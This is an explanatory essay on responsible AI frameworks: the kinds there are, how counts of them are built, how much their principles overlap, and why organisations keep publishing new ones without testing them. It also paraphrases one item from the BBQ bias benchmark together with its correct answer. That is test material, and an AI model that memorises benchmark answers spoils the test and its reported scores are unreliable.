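# Why responsible AI frameworks multiply faster than they are adopted or tested

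## What is a responsible AI framework, and what counts as adopting or testing one?

Responsible AI is a broad name for efforts to make artificial intelligence systems safe, fair and accountable, and to make sure they work as their makers intend. A responsible AI framework is any published scheme that aims to guide how people build, assess or use AI responsibly. It can be a short list of values, a spreadsheet of risks, bias-testing software or an international standard with its own auditors. Since about 2016, companies, governments, standards bodies and academics have published hundreds of these schemes. There are three separate questions about them: how many exist, how many organisations use them, and whether using them changes the systems that reach the public. People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

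### The kinds of framework

A principle set is a list of values that AI systems or their makers should honour. A prominent example is the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in May 2019 and updated in May 2024. They now have 47 adherents. The principles name five values: inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. They also include policy advice for governments. Most OECD instruments aren't legally binding, but JD Supra's *AI Watch* explains that a recommendation of this type is a political commitment that adherents are expected to try to carry out. The five values don't specify which error rates an engineer should compare before a release.

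A risk taxonomy classifies the harms or risks that AI can cause. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in November. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. (The draft uses "SI" where older documents use "AI", because a White House order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* notes that legal definitions stay the same for now.) A taxonomy gives people common names for what can go wrong, but its users decide how much risk to accept.

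Responsible AI tools are resources that practitioners can use directly, such as checklists, workshop guides, fairness-testing software and documentation templates. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, place them between ethical principles, which are too abstract to apply at work, and bare mathematical formulas for concepts like fairness, which take a lot of expertise to apply.

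The model card is the tool that comes up most often in this literature. It is a short structured document describing a model's intended use, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) introduced it so that people choosing between models could compare them on fairness and inclusion as well as accuracy. The paper included two completed cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. The template has nine sections, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022). The intended use section also covers out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended ones. The quantitative analyses section breaks down the model's performance by group, which matters because a smile detector can score well overall and still fail badly for one age group.

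A responsible AI benchmark is a standard test, with data and a score, for a property such as bias, truthfulness or safety. BBQ, from 2021, tests for social bias in question answering. In one item, a grandfather and grandson try to book a ride by phone, and the model has to answer which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

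A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2023) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as the first such standard for AI. It requires an organisation to set policies and objectives for AI, create processes to carry them out, check the results and make corrections. An organisation can seek certification against it, according to the *ISO/IEC 42001* page of BSI, which sells that certification. ISO describes the standard as a way to manage risk across an organisation rather than to examine the details of specific AI applications, so two certified companies could ship models of very different quality.

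NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) resembles ISO/IEC 42001 but offers guidance rather than requirements. It is voluntary and suits organisations of any size in any sector. It organises the work into four functions. "Govern" sets up responsibilities and a culture of managing risk, "map" identifies the context and what could go wrong in it, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" deals with them.

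Unlike everything above, the EU AI Act is a law, so companies cannot decline it. It sorts AI uses into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, which the Act permits under conditions. The Act also gives legal weight to some voluntary frameworks. If a high-risk system conforms to a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised, regulators presume that it meets the matching legal requirements.

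### A short chronology

The first wave, from 2016 to 2019, consisted mostly of principles. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its 23 Asilomar principles in January 2017. Google issued its list in June 2018, after staff protested the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The European Commission's expert group on AI and the OECD published theirs in spring 2019. Tools began to appear during this wave. Model cards date from October 2018, and IBM released a fairness-testing toolkit the same year.

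Standards and law came next. NIST released its framework in January 2023, and at the launch its director, Laurie Locascio, said it would help organisations with AI principles "to convert those principles into practice", as Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported. Critics had complained that the first wave failed to do this. Researchers call the distance between the values an organisation states and what its staff do the principles-to-practice gap. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and the EU published the AI Act in July 2024.

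Around the same time, the companies building the most advanced models started writing frontier safety frameworks. These policies state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the developer will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

None of these waves replaced the one before. In late 2025, *EvalCards* (2025) proposed another documentation template, arguing that model cards predate today's general-purpose models and have no dedicated place for safety evaluations. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) gave its examiners a six-pillar framework for judging how banks use AI. In September 2026, technology executives joined President Trump to sign a voluntary framework for regulating themselves, Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To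 Super Intelligence*.

Binding rules have moved more slowly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards supporting the rules for high-risk AI systems. The EU then postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. One of the standards came out in October 2026.

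### Endorsement, use and effect

"Adoption" can mean at least three things. Endorsement means saying that one follows a framework, and a signature or press release proves it. Use means applying the framework in actual work, and showing it takes evidence of that work, such as completed forms, test logs or minutes of a review. Effect means building or deciding differently because of the framework. Effect is much harder to show, since it requires some idea of what the organisation would have done otherwise.

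Suppose a lender has 40 AI models in service, and in January its chief executive endorses model cards by announcing that every model will get one. If staff have filled in 30 cards by June, the lender is also using them, though perhaps only superficially, since somebody may have pasted the same paragraph about limitations into all 30.

In July a reviewer reads the card for a new loan-approval model and notices that the model wrongly rejects applicants over 60 twice as often as younger ones. The reviewer tells the product manager, who delays the launch until the team has retrained the model. The card has had an effect if the launch would otherwise have gone ahead, but not if the legal department had already found the problem through its own testing. If the retrained model then rejects fewer creditworthy older people, the lender has avoided a harm, which was presumably the purpose of the January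 announcement.

The process can fail at any step. Berman and colleagues describe a practitioner who finds a documentation template easy to complete in a trial but then can't get a manager to allow time for it in the working week.

A survey that asked only whether the lender has a responsible AI policy would record a yes in January, before anyone has written a single card. Business surveys do cover more than policies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes one, run with the consultancy McKinsey, that rates companies on a four-point maturity scale. The top rating describes comprehensive practices in full operation, but a company could earn it honestly without ever having changed a launch, so even a perfect score is evidence only of use.

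Counting documents comes closer to measuring what developers do. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards and the contents of their sections. Applied to the lender, this method would find the 30 cards and probably the pasted paragraph, but only if the lender had published them. A company that kept thorough cards on an internal server would count as having none. The method would miss the July conversation between the reviewer and the product manager in either case. The study also reported that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which is evidence that documentation affects which models people choose, but not that it changes how developers build them.

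An experiment could test whether model cards change decisions like the one in July. The lender could require cards for a random half of its next 40 models, then compare how often reviewers delay or alter a launch in each half and how many customers are wrongly rejected. However, twenty models in each half is a small sample, and staff who had learned from the cards would apply the same habits to models without them. If random assignment were impossible, the lender could introduce cards in one department before the others and compare how each department's record changed over the same months. Either design would provide some evidence about the cards' effect at this lender, but wouldn't measure how many other lenders use them.

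### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

Endorsement, use and effect describe what an organisation does. Usability, efficacy and effectiveness describe what a test of a tool can establish. Berman and colleagues take the definitions of these three terms from fields with longer experience of evaluation, such as medicine and education. Usability is how easily the intended people can work with a tool. Efficacy is whether the tool produces the intended result under ideal test conditions. Effectiveness is whether using it causes the intended result in a real setting.

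For the lender's template, a usability test might ask a dozen data scientists to complete a card and say where they got stuck. An efficacy test might give two groups of reviewers the same flawed model, one group with a card and one without, and count how many in each find the flaw. Only something like the trial with 40 models would test effectiveness, because the reviewer has to persuade a product manager with a deadline only in that setting.

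Berman and colleagues argue that laboratory findings about usability often carry over to real work, since someone who can operate a piece of software in a study, on a familiar computer with familiar data, can probably operate it at work. The inference is much weaker for effectiveness, because AI development is a team activity and the laboratory leaves out the rest of the team. Most of the evaluations Berman and colleagues reviewed concerned usability.

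Ease of use can even make a tool less effective. Many of these tools are meant to interrupt the usual way of working, on the theory that working this way lets unfair systems through. A template that fits easily into everyone's routine may fit because it doesn't change how they work.

### What it would take to compare publication with adoption and testing

Showing that frameworks multiply faster than organisations adopt them means comparing two rates of growth. This requires a dated list of frameworks, with a consistent rule for whether a second edition or a lightly adapted copy counts as new, and repeated measurements of use in the same population of organisations.

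The number of frameworks and the share of companies using at least one are in different units. Both could double, for example, if the number rose from 100 to 200 and the share from 30% to 60%. But the share can't go above 100%, so if publication continues, the number of frameworks will eventually grow faster, even if every company uses one. A fairer measure is the proportion of published frameworks used by anyone other than their makers.

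Data on adoption are poor. Berman and colleagues tried to select widely adopted tools for their review, but found that direct measures, such as monthly users, are not public. They relied instead on indirect signs such as academic citations and copies of the code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They found no evidence of use for seven of the 27 tools they chose. Governments' uptake of the OECD Principles is easier to track. According to a document from the Austrian Federal Chancellery, the main method at national level is a survey of AI policies, updated twice a year. The survey records whether governments wrote policies but can't show whether any AI system changed as a result.

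Comparing publication with testing means recording, for each framework, whether anyone has tested it and whether the test concerned usability, efficacy or effectiveness. A framework published last month has had no chance to be tested, so a burst of new publications would lower the share of frameworks tested even if evaluators were working as hard as ever. It therefore makes sense to compare frameworks of the same age.

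NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) has been out long enough to evaluate. When the framework was published, NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) left evaluation to future work, and NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023) included plans to develop methods for this with specialists in programme evaluation. NIST expected the framework's benefits to include an explicit process for deciding whether to deploy a system. An evaluator could check this by comparing launch decisions in organisations that use the framework with those in similar organisations that don't.

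Measuring the harms avoided would be harder because, according to Stanford HAI, the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist. Other fields have central collections of evidence, such as the US Department of Education's What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses the evidence on teaching programmes so that schools can look up whether a curriculum has been shown to help. Berman and colleagues looked for a central collection of evaluations of responsible AI tools and found none, nor any central list of the tools.

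## How many frameworks are there, and how much do they repeat one another?

Nobody keeps a complete list of responsible AI frameworks. Published counts range from 21 documents to more than 1,000, mostly because teams differed in what they chose to count. The inventories consistently show a steep rise starting around 2017, but they are much less informative about the years since 2020.

### The inventories of principles

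Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made one of the first systematic counts of AI ethics guidelines. They had no database to search, so they started with four web pages that collected links to them, which gave them 27 usable guidelines. They found 28 more by searching Google for six phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and checking the first 200 results for each. They found another 17 by following up references in those documents, and 12 by watching for new releases until 23 April 2019. Of the 84 guidelines, 88% dated from after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18.

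In early 2018, Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center felt that a new set of AI principles was arriving "every other day", and collected them in browser tabs and printouts, according to the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), leaving out those about neighbouring fields such as robotics and data science. Hagendorff compared 21 in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), chosen because they mattered in international debate and were less than five years old. Both studies set out to compare what the documents contain, so their totals are of almost no use for estimating how many existed.

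AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, opened a public inventory of guidelines in 2019 and invited people to submit more. The total in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) is 173 on the project description page but 167 on the front page. The inventory leaves out laws because it was meant to sort guidelines by whether the organisations behind them could enforce them, and laws are binding by definition. Haas and Gießler reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* (2020) that only a fraction of the guidelines had an enforcement mechanism. The project never had dedicated funding, and attempts to crowdsource its upkeep failed. AlgorithmWatch stopped taking submissions in April 2024, and the inventory is now an archive.

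Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) compiled the largest collection of this type, 200 guidelines from 37 countries, in *Worldwide AI ethics*. They combined 167 documents from AlgorithmWatch with 90 from another public list, removed the duplicates, and searched the web for more. At least 57 of the 257 listed entries must have dropped out, as duplicates or for some other reason such as language. Of the 200 guidelines, 129 appeared between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018 alone.

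Corrêa and colleagues' data can establish that the number of new guidelines rose, but can't show that the boom ended in 2019. They took much of their starting material from AlgorithmWatch's inventory, which was last updated in April 2020, according to its front page. A guideline published in 2021 therefore had a much smaller chance of ending up in their collection than one published in 2018.

### Government databases and the newest count

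The OECD keeps a database of national AI policies. National officials and OECD analysts have been adding entries since 2019, according to *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), the database's entry about itself. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) reports that the database covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. The Cybil Portal, a website about building cybersecurity capacity, describes the database at an earlier stage, when it had over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries, territories and unions.

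Many of these thousand initiatives are not frameworks. In *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, strategies form the largest group, followed by funded projects, new governance bodies, computing infrastructure, and then principles and guidance. Belgium listed a research programme that began in 1986, and Australia listed a scheme from 1991 that pays for collaboration between researchers and industry. Neither was created to make AI responsible, although both may be good policies.

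In the newest large count, from April 2026, researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology classified over 1,000 documents from AGORA, a dataset of AI governance documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). They also recorded each document's legislative status, so the total includes the kind of document that AlgorithmWatch deliberately left out.

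Jobin's 84 documents in April 2019 and AGORA's 1,000 in April 2026 can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because the two counts measure different things. Comparing them would imply a twelvefold increase in seven years, with the number doubling just under every two years. These inventories also provide little information about tools, of which Berman and colleagues found 243.

### Growth in the research literature

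Bibliometric studies, which count a field's publications, at least use the same rule for every year. *Mapping responsible artificial intelligence in business and management* (2025) analysed 1,942 papers published from 1981 to 2025 and indexed in Scopus, a large database of academic work. It found average growth of 13.12% a year, at which output doubles about every 5.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1312). This average covers more than four decades, most of them before the first wave of principle sets, so it probably understates recent growth.

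Conference papers on responsible AI have multiplied faster. Stanford HAI's keyword search of six leading AI conferences found 329 such papers in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025, an increase of about 29% a year.

AI research as a whole was also growing very quickly. At the four general conferences in the group, responsible AI papers made up roughly 8% of accepted work in 2025. Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019, which is only approximately right, because the share at one of the four, AAAI, fell from around 13% to 8% in the final year. If the overall share hasn't changed, responsible AI papers have multiplied about as fast as papers on everything else. Corrêa and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that between 2016 and 2019 AI research output rose by just over 120% in China and almost 70% in the United States. At those rates, output doubles in about 2.6 and 3.9 years, compared with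 5.6 years for the business and management papers, although the periods differ.

None of this shows that responsible AI has claimed a growing share of researchers' attention. It is also only indirect evidence about frameworks. The largest category in Stanford HAI's data is security and safety, with 641 papers in 2025, and it could include papers that don't propose a framework, such as one on making an image classifier harder to fool.

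### What distorts the counts

Counts of papers and guidelines depend on the search terms used. Corrêa and colleagues estimated that about 2% of papers submitted in 2021 to NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, concerned safety, fairness, privacy or interpretability. Stanford HAI used keywords covering roughly the same topics and put the share of accepted papers at about 8%. Some of the gap may come from comparing submitted with accepted papers, but a fourfold difference suggests that much of any such number depends on which papers the researchers chose to count as relevant. Counts of guidelines have the same problem. Jobin and colleagues searched for "principles", "guidelines" and "ethical AI", so a company's list was harder to find if the company called it a code of conduct. Corrêa and colleagues added "code of conduct" to their search.

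The researchers' languages limit what they can find. Jobin and colleagues could include documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Their list of 84 has none issued in China or in any African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues replaced Italian and Greek with Portuguese and Spanish, and found seven documents from Latin America. They found 11 from China and 58 from the United States, even though China published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019 and the United States about 74,000. They suspect this is partly because of their language limits and because they didn't know where to look.

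Duplicates are fairly easy to remove when two lists contain the same file, but revised editions are harder. The 84 documents include the AI Now Institute's annual reports for 2016, 2017 and 2018 as three entries. Both this set and Hagendorff's much smaller sample include two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE. Counting editions separately can be reasonable, because a new one may contain new recommendations, but it makes an organisation that updates its guidance every year seem to have produced ten frameworks in a decade.

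Overlapping categories cause a similar problem within a single dataset. Stanford HAI's four subtopics add up to 1,756 papers in 2025, 235 more than the actual total, because a paper on both privacy and fairness counts toward both.

Citations also don't show that people use a framework. The 1,942 business and management papers have an average of 25.79 citations each, or about 50,000 altogether, and every one of those could come from an academic who has never worked on an AI product. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined which guidelines Chinese scholars refer to when they discuss the ethics of AI. Of the 110 papers that referred to any, 40 mentioned the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and nearly as many, 37, mentioned Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which he invented for science fiction stories.

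### The same principles, with different meanings

Principle sets have very similar headings, however many there are. The table shows the share of documents that included each theme. Its figures for Fjeld's study come from Corrêa and colleagues.

| Theme | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness or justice | 81% | 100% |
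| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 97% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

The most common principles were the same in Hagendorff's sample, where accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 77% of documents. Corrêa and colleagues found much the same top five in their 200 guidelines. The four reviews' samples partly overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples would be. For example, Google's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's lists of principles are in both Hagendorff's sample and Jobin's.

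The agreement also depends on how broadly each theme is defined. Jobin and colleagues grouped equality, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision and the distribution of benefits under justice and fairness. A document that calls for wheelchair-friendly interfaces and one that calls for compensation after a wrongful decision would both count towards the 81%. Corrêa and colleagues also merged similar principles, and kept a category only if it came up more than ten times. This rule removes unusual principles from the results, which makes the documents look more alike than they are.

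The frameworks overlap less on some themes. In Jobin's sample, sustainability appeared in 14 documents, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six. Concrete proposals were also rare. Only four documents in Hagendorff's sample called for certifying AI products.

The documents share headings but disagree about basic things. Transparency was the most common principle in Jobin's sample, but the guidelines that endorse it differ on whether developers should disclose their source code, their use of data, the limits of the system, or how much they have invested in AI. Data protection authorities and nonprofits tended to favour audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The guidelines also differ on whether responsibility lies with developers, designers, institutions or whole industries, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.

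Privacy is an even clearer case. Corrêa and colleagues recount how Fjeld and colleagues compared a Chinese white paper on AI standards with an Indian discussion paper on national strategy. Both count as documents about privacy, but the Chinese one accepts that AI may gather more information about people than they have consented to give, while the Indian one argues for educating the population on a massive scale so that consent is meaningful. Definitions of fairness differ too. A policy paper from the Internet Society, a nonprofit, defines it as AI providing economic and social opportunities for everyone, while a set of principles from New Zealand defines it as AI not causing unjust harm. A system that benefits only the rich could meet New Zealand's definition but not the Internet Society's.

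Principles can conflict even when everyone agrees on their definitions. Jobin and colleagues point out that reducing bias may require larger and more diverse datasets, whereas privacy may require giving people more control over their data. For example, a bank that wants to check whether its lending model treats ethnic minorities fairly needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which many of them would rather not disclose. A list that only names "fairness" and "privacy" doesn't help the bank resolve this conflict, and neither does a second list with the same two words.

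### How the MIT AI Risk Repository merged the taxonomies

Classifications of AI risk have multiplied too. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is an attempt to combine them in one public database. In April 2024 the team searched Scopus and seven preprint servers, which host papers that journals have not yet reviewed. Together with references and expert suggestions, the search produced 17,288 records. Software ranked these by likely relevance, and the team stopped screening after 7,945, when further reading seemed unlikely to turn up anything useful. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74 in the March 2026 version.

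The researchers copied every category of risk from each document, 1,725 in all. They then tried to sort these risks into an existing taxonomy, changing its categories and sorting again until the risks fit. They did this twice, which produced two taxonomies. One covers causes, classifying each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The other covers the type of harm, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

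The exercise shows why matching words isn't enough. "Privacy" might mean that a model leaks sensitive information from its training data in one source taxonomy, and freedom from government surveillance in another. The merged scheme puts leaks in a subdomain on compromised privacy and groups malicious surveillance with disinformation and other forms of influence at scale. The team placed 87% of the risks in the 24 subdomains. Some entries didn't fit anywhere, such as "Governance - Regulation", which one source listed as a risk without explaining what was risky about it.

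The average taxonomy covers eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. If 74 taxonomies cover eight subdomains each, the average subdomain appears in about 25 of them, so the overlap is large. Coverage is uneven, though. More than three quarters of the documents discuss the broad domain of AI system safety and failures, and more than three quarters discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% discuss the risks of many AI systems interacting, and only two documents discuss the welfare of AI systems themselves.

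The database has grown steadily, but its growth doesn't measure how quickly people write taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports 43 frameworks in August 2024, with 13 added that December, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. Five of the last nine were from 2023 or 2024, including a British government paper written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, but the team had not included them before. The proportion of experts' suggestions that qualified fell from half (22 of 44) in the period to March 2025 to 12% (nine of 78) in the rest of that year. This might mean that fewer original taxonomies are appearing, or equally that experts suggested the obvious candidates first.

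Slattery and colleagues hope their work will reduce duplication, though it has also added two more taxonomies. They haven't yet tested whether people outside the team would sort the same risk into the same category, which matters if the scheme is to serve as a common language.

### Redundancy or useful specialisation?

This repetition may mean that most new frameworks are redundant and their authors could have adopted an existing one. Alternatively, each framework may adapt common values to a particular sector, country or technology. In that case we should expect a shared core, just as we expect every country's highway code to include speed limits.

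The general principle sets of 2017 to 2019 are better described as redundant. Judging by their titles, only a handful of the 84 documents in Jobin's sample concern a single sector, such as radiology, the courts or self-driving cars. Only three address developers or designers specifically, and 13 don't specify an audience. Corrêa and colleagues found that only 2% of the 200 guidelines they reviewed included practical ways to carry out the principles.

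Some repetition could still be useful. In Jobin's sample, 24 documents address the issuing organisation's own staff or members, or others in its sphere of activity. A company might benefit from copying another's principles word for word if it also gave someone the authority to stop a launch. But Haas and Gießler found that few guidelines have enforcement mechanisms, which suggests that this is uncommon.

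Healthcare should be a good case for specialised guidelines, since a wrong answer can injure a patient. *AI Through Ethical Lenses* selected eight guidelines for AI in healthcare, ranging from two pages to 114. Four deal with general good practice, and only the World Health Organization's focuses on ethics and governance. Eight is few compared with the hundreds of general documents, although the selection criteria will have excluded some healthcare guidelines.

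The case for specialisation is stronger among recent risk taxonomies. The nine that the MIT team added in December 2025 include three that specialise by technology, covering robots and other AI with a physical body, AI agents that do scientific research, and public chatbots. The repository can't show whether specialising by sector or region is worthwhile, because Slattery and colleagues excluded taxonomies limited to one sector or location. They also excluded those limited to one category of risk, so the average of eight subdomains describes taxonomies meant to be broad.

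Better evidence would come from comparing what frameworks require people to do. Suppose two similar hospital teams assess the same diagnostic system, one using a general framework and the other a medical one. If both run the same tests and reach the same decision, the medical framework is redundant, even if it uses many clinical terms, but the specialisation is justified if it leads the team to check the system on scans from an older machine and the check reveals a fault.

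Regional frameworks could be judged in a similar way. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of commonsense reasoning when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of the standard language. A Slovenian framework that required testing in dialect would add a requirement that a general call for fairness leaves out. A framework that only translated the OECD's five values into Slovenian might help people read them, but it wouldn't give engineers a new test to run.

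## Why do people keep writing new frameworks?

Most of the general principle sets published from 2017 to 2019 repeated one another. The simplest explanation for why so many organisations still wrote one is that publishing a framework benefits the publisher even if nobody else uses it. A researcher gets a paper, and a minister gets an announcement. Testing a framework takes longer, costs more, and may show that it makes no difference.

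### Researchers

Journals and conferences reward originality. A new framework is original almost by definition, while testing an existing one can look routine. So some researchers who set out to study the lack of implementation end up writing new frameworks themselves.

In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues from Stanford University and the luxury group LVMH assessed AI systems at a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units. The company had a charter of AI principles for every unit but was still working out how to check compliance. The researchers note that many frameworks exist but few studies examine how they perform in complicated organisations. They write that their goal was to adapt existing frameworks instead of developing a new one, but they still propose a new framework,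 ARGO, which combines shared minimum standards, central advisers and local implementation.

Legara, Jose and Martinez followed a similar path in *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026). They work at the AI research centre of the Philippine education department and describe two AI systems that stalled in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs. Its developers had an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to extend data collection to other schools because they had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The other analyses children's reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. They argue that model cards, NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are mostly about the AI system or the organisation that develops and manages it, and neglect the institution that has to use it. They propose a framework called Institutional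 Alignment Readiness (IAR), which covers five conditions, including a budget that lasts beyond the pilot and enough qualified staff to act on the results.

Legara and colleagues identify a real gap. A school that can't help the children a system flags shouldn't use it, and a model card wouldn't reveal the problem. But the reading system's internal reviewers had already demanded referral routes, limits on who could see the risk scores, and a plan for changes of leadership, apparently without using IAR. The framework might help less careful reviewers elsewhere, but the two cases can't show that, because Legara and colleagues derived the framework from them. They acknowledge that the cases don't validate it.

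Two papers can illustrate how much more work it takes to test a framework than to write one, but they can't establish how common this pattern is. The project that led to ARGO had a one-year timetable and needed a company willing to open its files. To find out whether ARGO works, researchers would need a company to adopt it, and then a second assessment at least as long as the first. A paper on that assessment would also be harder to publish if it found that ARGO didn't work.

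### Companies, governments and consultancies

Companies want customers, staff and regulators to trust systems they mostly can't inspect. Some may also hope that voluntary commitments will make legislation look unnecessary. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in a July essay, suggesting a US-led body similar to the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Such a body could bring real outside scrutiny, but it could also let the companies help write rules that Congress would otherwise write for them. An executive could sincerely want both, and a press release wouldn't show which motive was behind the proposal.

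Governments want to show that they are acting, and a declaration is much quicker to produce than a law. For example, political leaders and company executives agreed to the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Macron, and the French presidency posted it as a press release that evening.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to establishing "a common framework" for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. This would add another framework to the existing ones they intend to build on. They credit five earlier initiatives and meetings with laying the groundwork.

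The Paris Call mentions the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but sets no deadlines. It also sets no common risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. One such limit could be a level of cyberattack skill above which no signatory would release a model. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth. Developers agree to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company satisfied with its current arrangements could sign without changing anything.

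Other commitments are firmer. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and anyone can check in a year whether they have. They promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, although how much this requires depends on the authorities.

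Seven weeks earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the softer Paris text, but Google, Meta, China and the United States still didn't. The next day, The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported another declaration that week, from outside Macron's meeting.

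New frameworks also create work for people who explain them. By 10 November the German IT firm ctsd had published an article on the Call for companies. *Pariser KI-Erklärung* (2026) told them what they needed to know about it, including that nobody could enforce it in court. Consultancies and certifiers can charge for training staff in a framework, auditing against it, and working out how it relates to the previous one. They have little reason to want fewer frameworks, especially if the frameworks are hard to understand.

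### Formal policies as ceremony

Sociologists were studying this kind of behaviour long before anyone wrote AI principles. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt policies, departments and procedures because society sees them as signs of a properly run organisation, rather than because they help to coordinate work, as was conventionally thought. They called such beliefs myths, meaning that people take them for granted without checking whether the procedures work. Conforming brings an organisation legitimacy and resources and makes it more likely to survive, even if the procedures don't make it more efficient.

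Ceremony matters most where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast cars, which customers and governments can inspect one by one, with high school graduates, who are much harder to discredit. A hiring model is more like the graduate, because a rejected applicant can't tell whether the model was fair, and the employer may not know either.

Conforming creates a problem because the official rules are general while the work is specific, and rules from different sources can conflict. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations deal with this by decoupling, or keeping the formal policy while staff work as circumstances require. The organisation then has a reason to avoid evaluation, since an evaluator would record the mismatch. They observe that hospitals try to ignore information about cure rates, and that the US federal government usually evaluated social programmes it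 only partly controlled rather than those it ran itself.

This part of the theory explains why testing is rare as well as why frameworks are common. If a company's AI principles already win it customers' trust, the company has little to gain from a study of whether the principles changed any products, because a favourable result would only confirm what customers already believed.

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations so similar. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a large customer that demands an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Mimetic copying happens under uncertainty, for example when a company that doesn't know what responsible AI involves borrows the headings from Google's list. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods and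 take them from one employer to the next.

These processes would explain why so many principle sets share the same headings, but they don't fully explain why organisations write their own instead of signing an existing one. One reason may be that a company gets more credit for "our principles" than for being the 48th adherent to someone else's. Writing principles also takes little effort. Meyer and Rowan remark that the building blocks of formal organisations lie all around and take only a little entrepreneurial energy to assemble, and the same applies to AI principles, which someone could write in an afternoon.

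Decoupling can occur even when staff follow the policy. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes a gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends. If the lender from the earlier example promised model cards and staff never wrote any, the gap would be between policy and practice, which here means between endorsement and use. If staff completed all 40 cards carefully but the lender rejected just as many creditworthy older people as before, the gap would be between means and ends, or between use and effect.

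Bromley and Powell consider the second kind more common and more consequential today, because outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what their policies require. They expect it to complicate internal structures, divert resources from core goals, and keep organisations constantly reforming. Constant reform would produce a steady supply of frameworks. If a company can't tell whether its framework works, it can't show that the framework is worth keeping, and a new head of responsible AI can always propose a better one.

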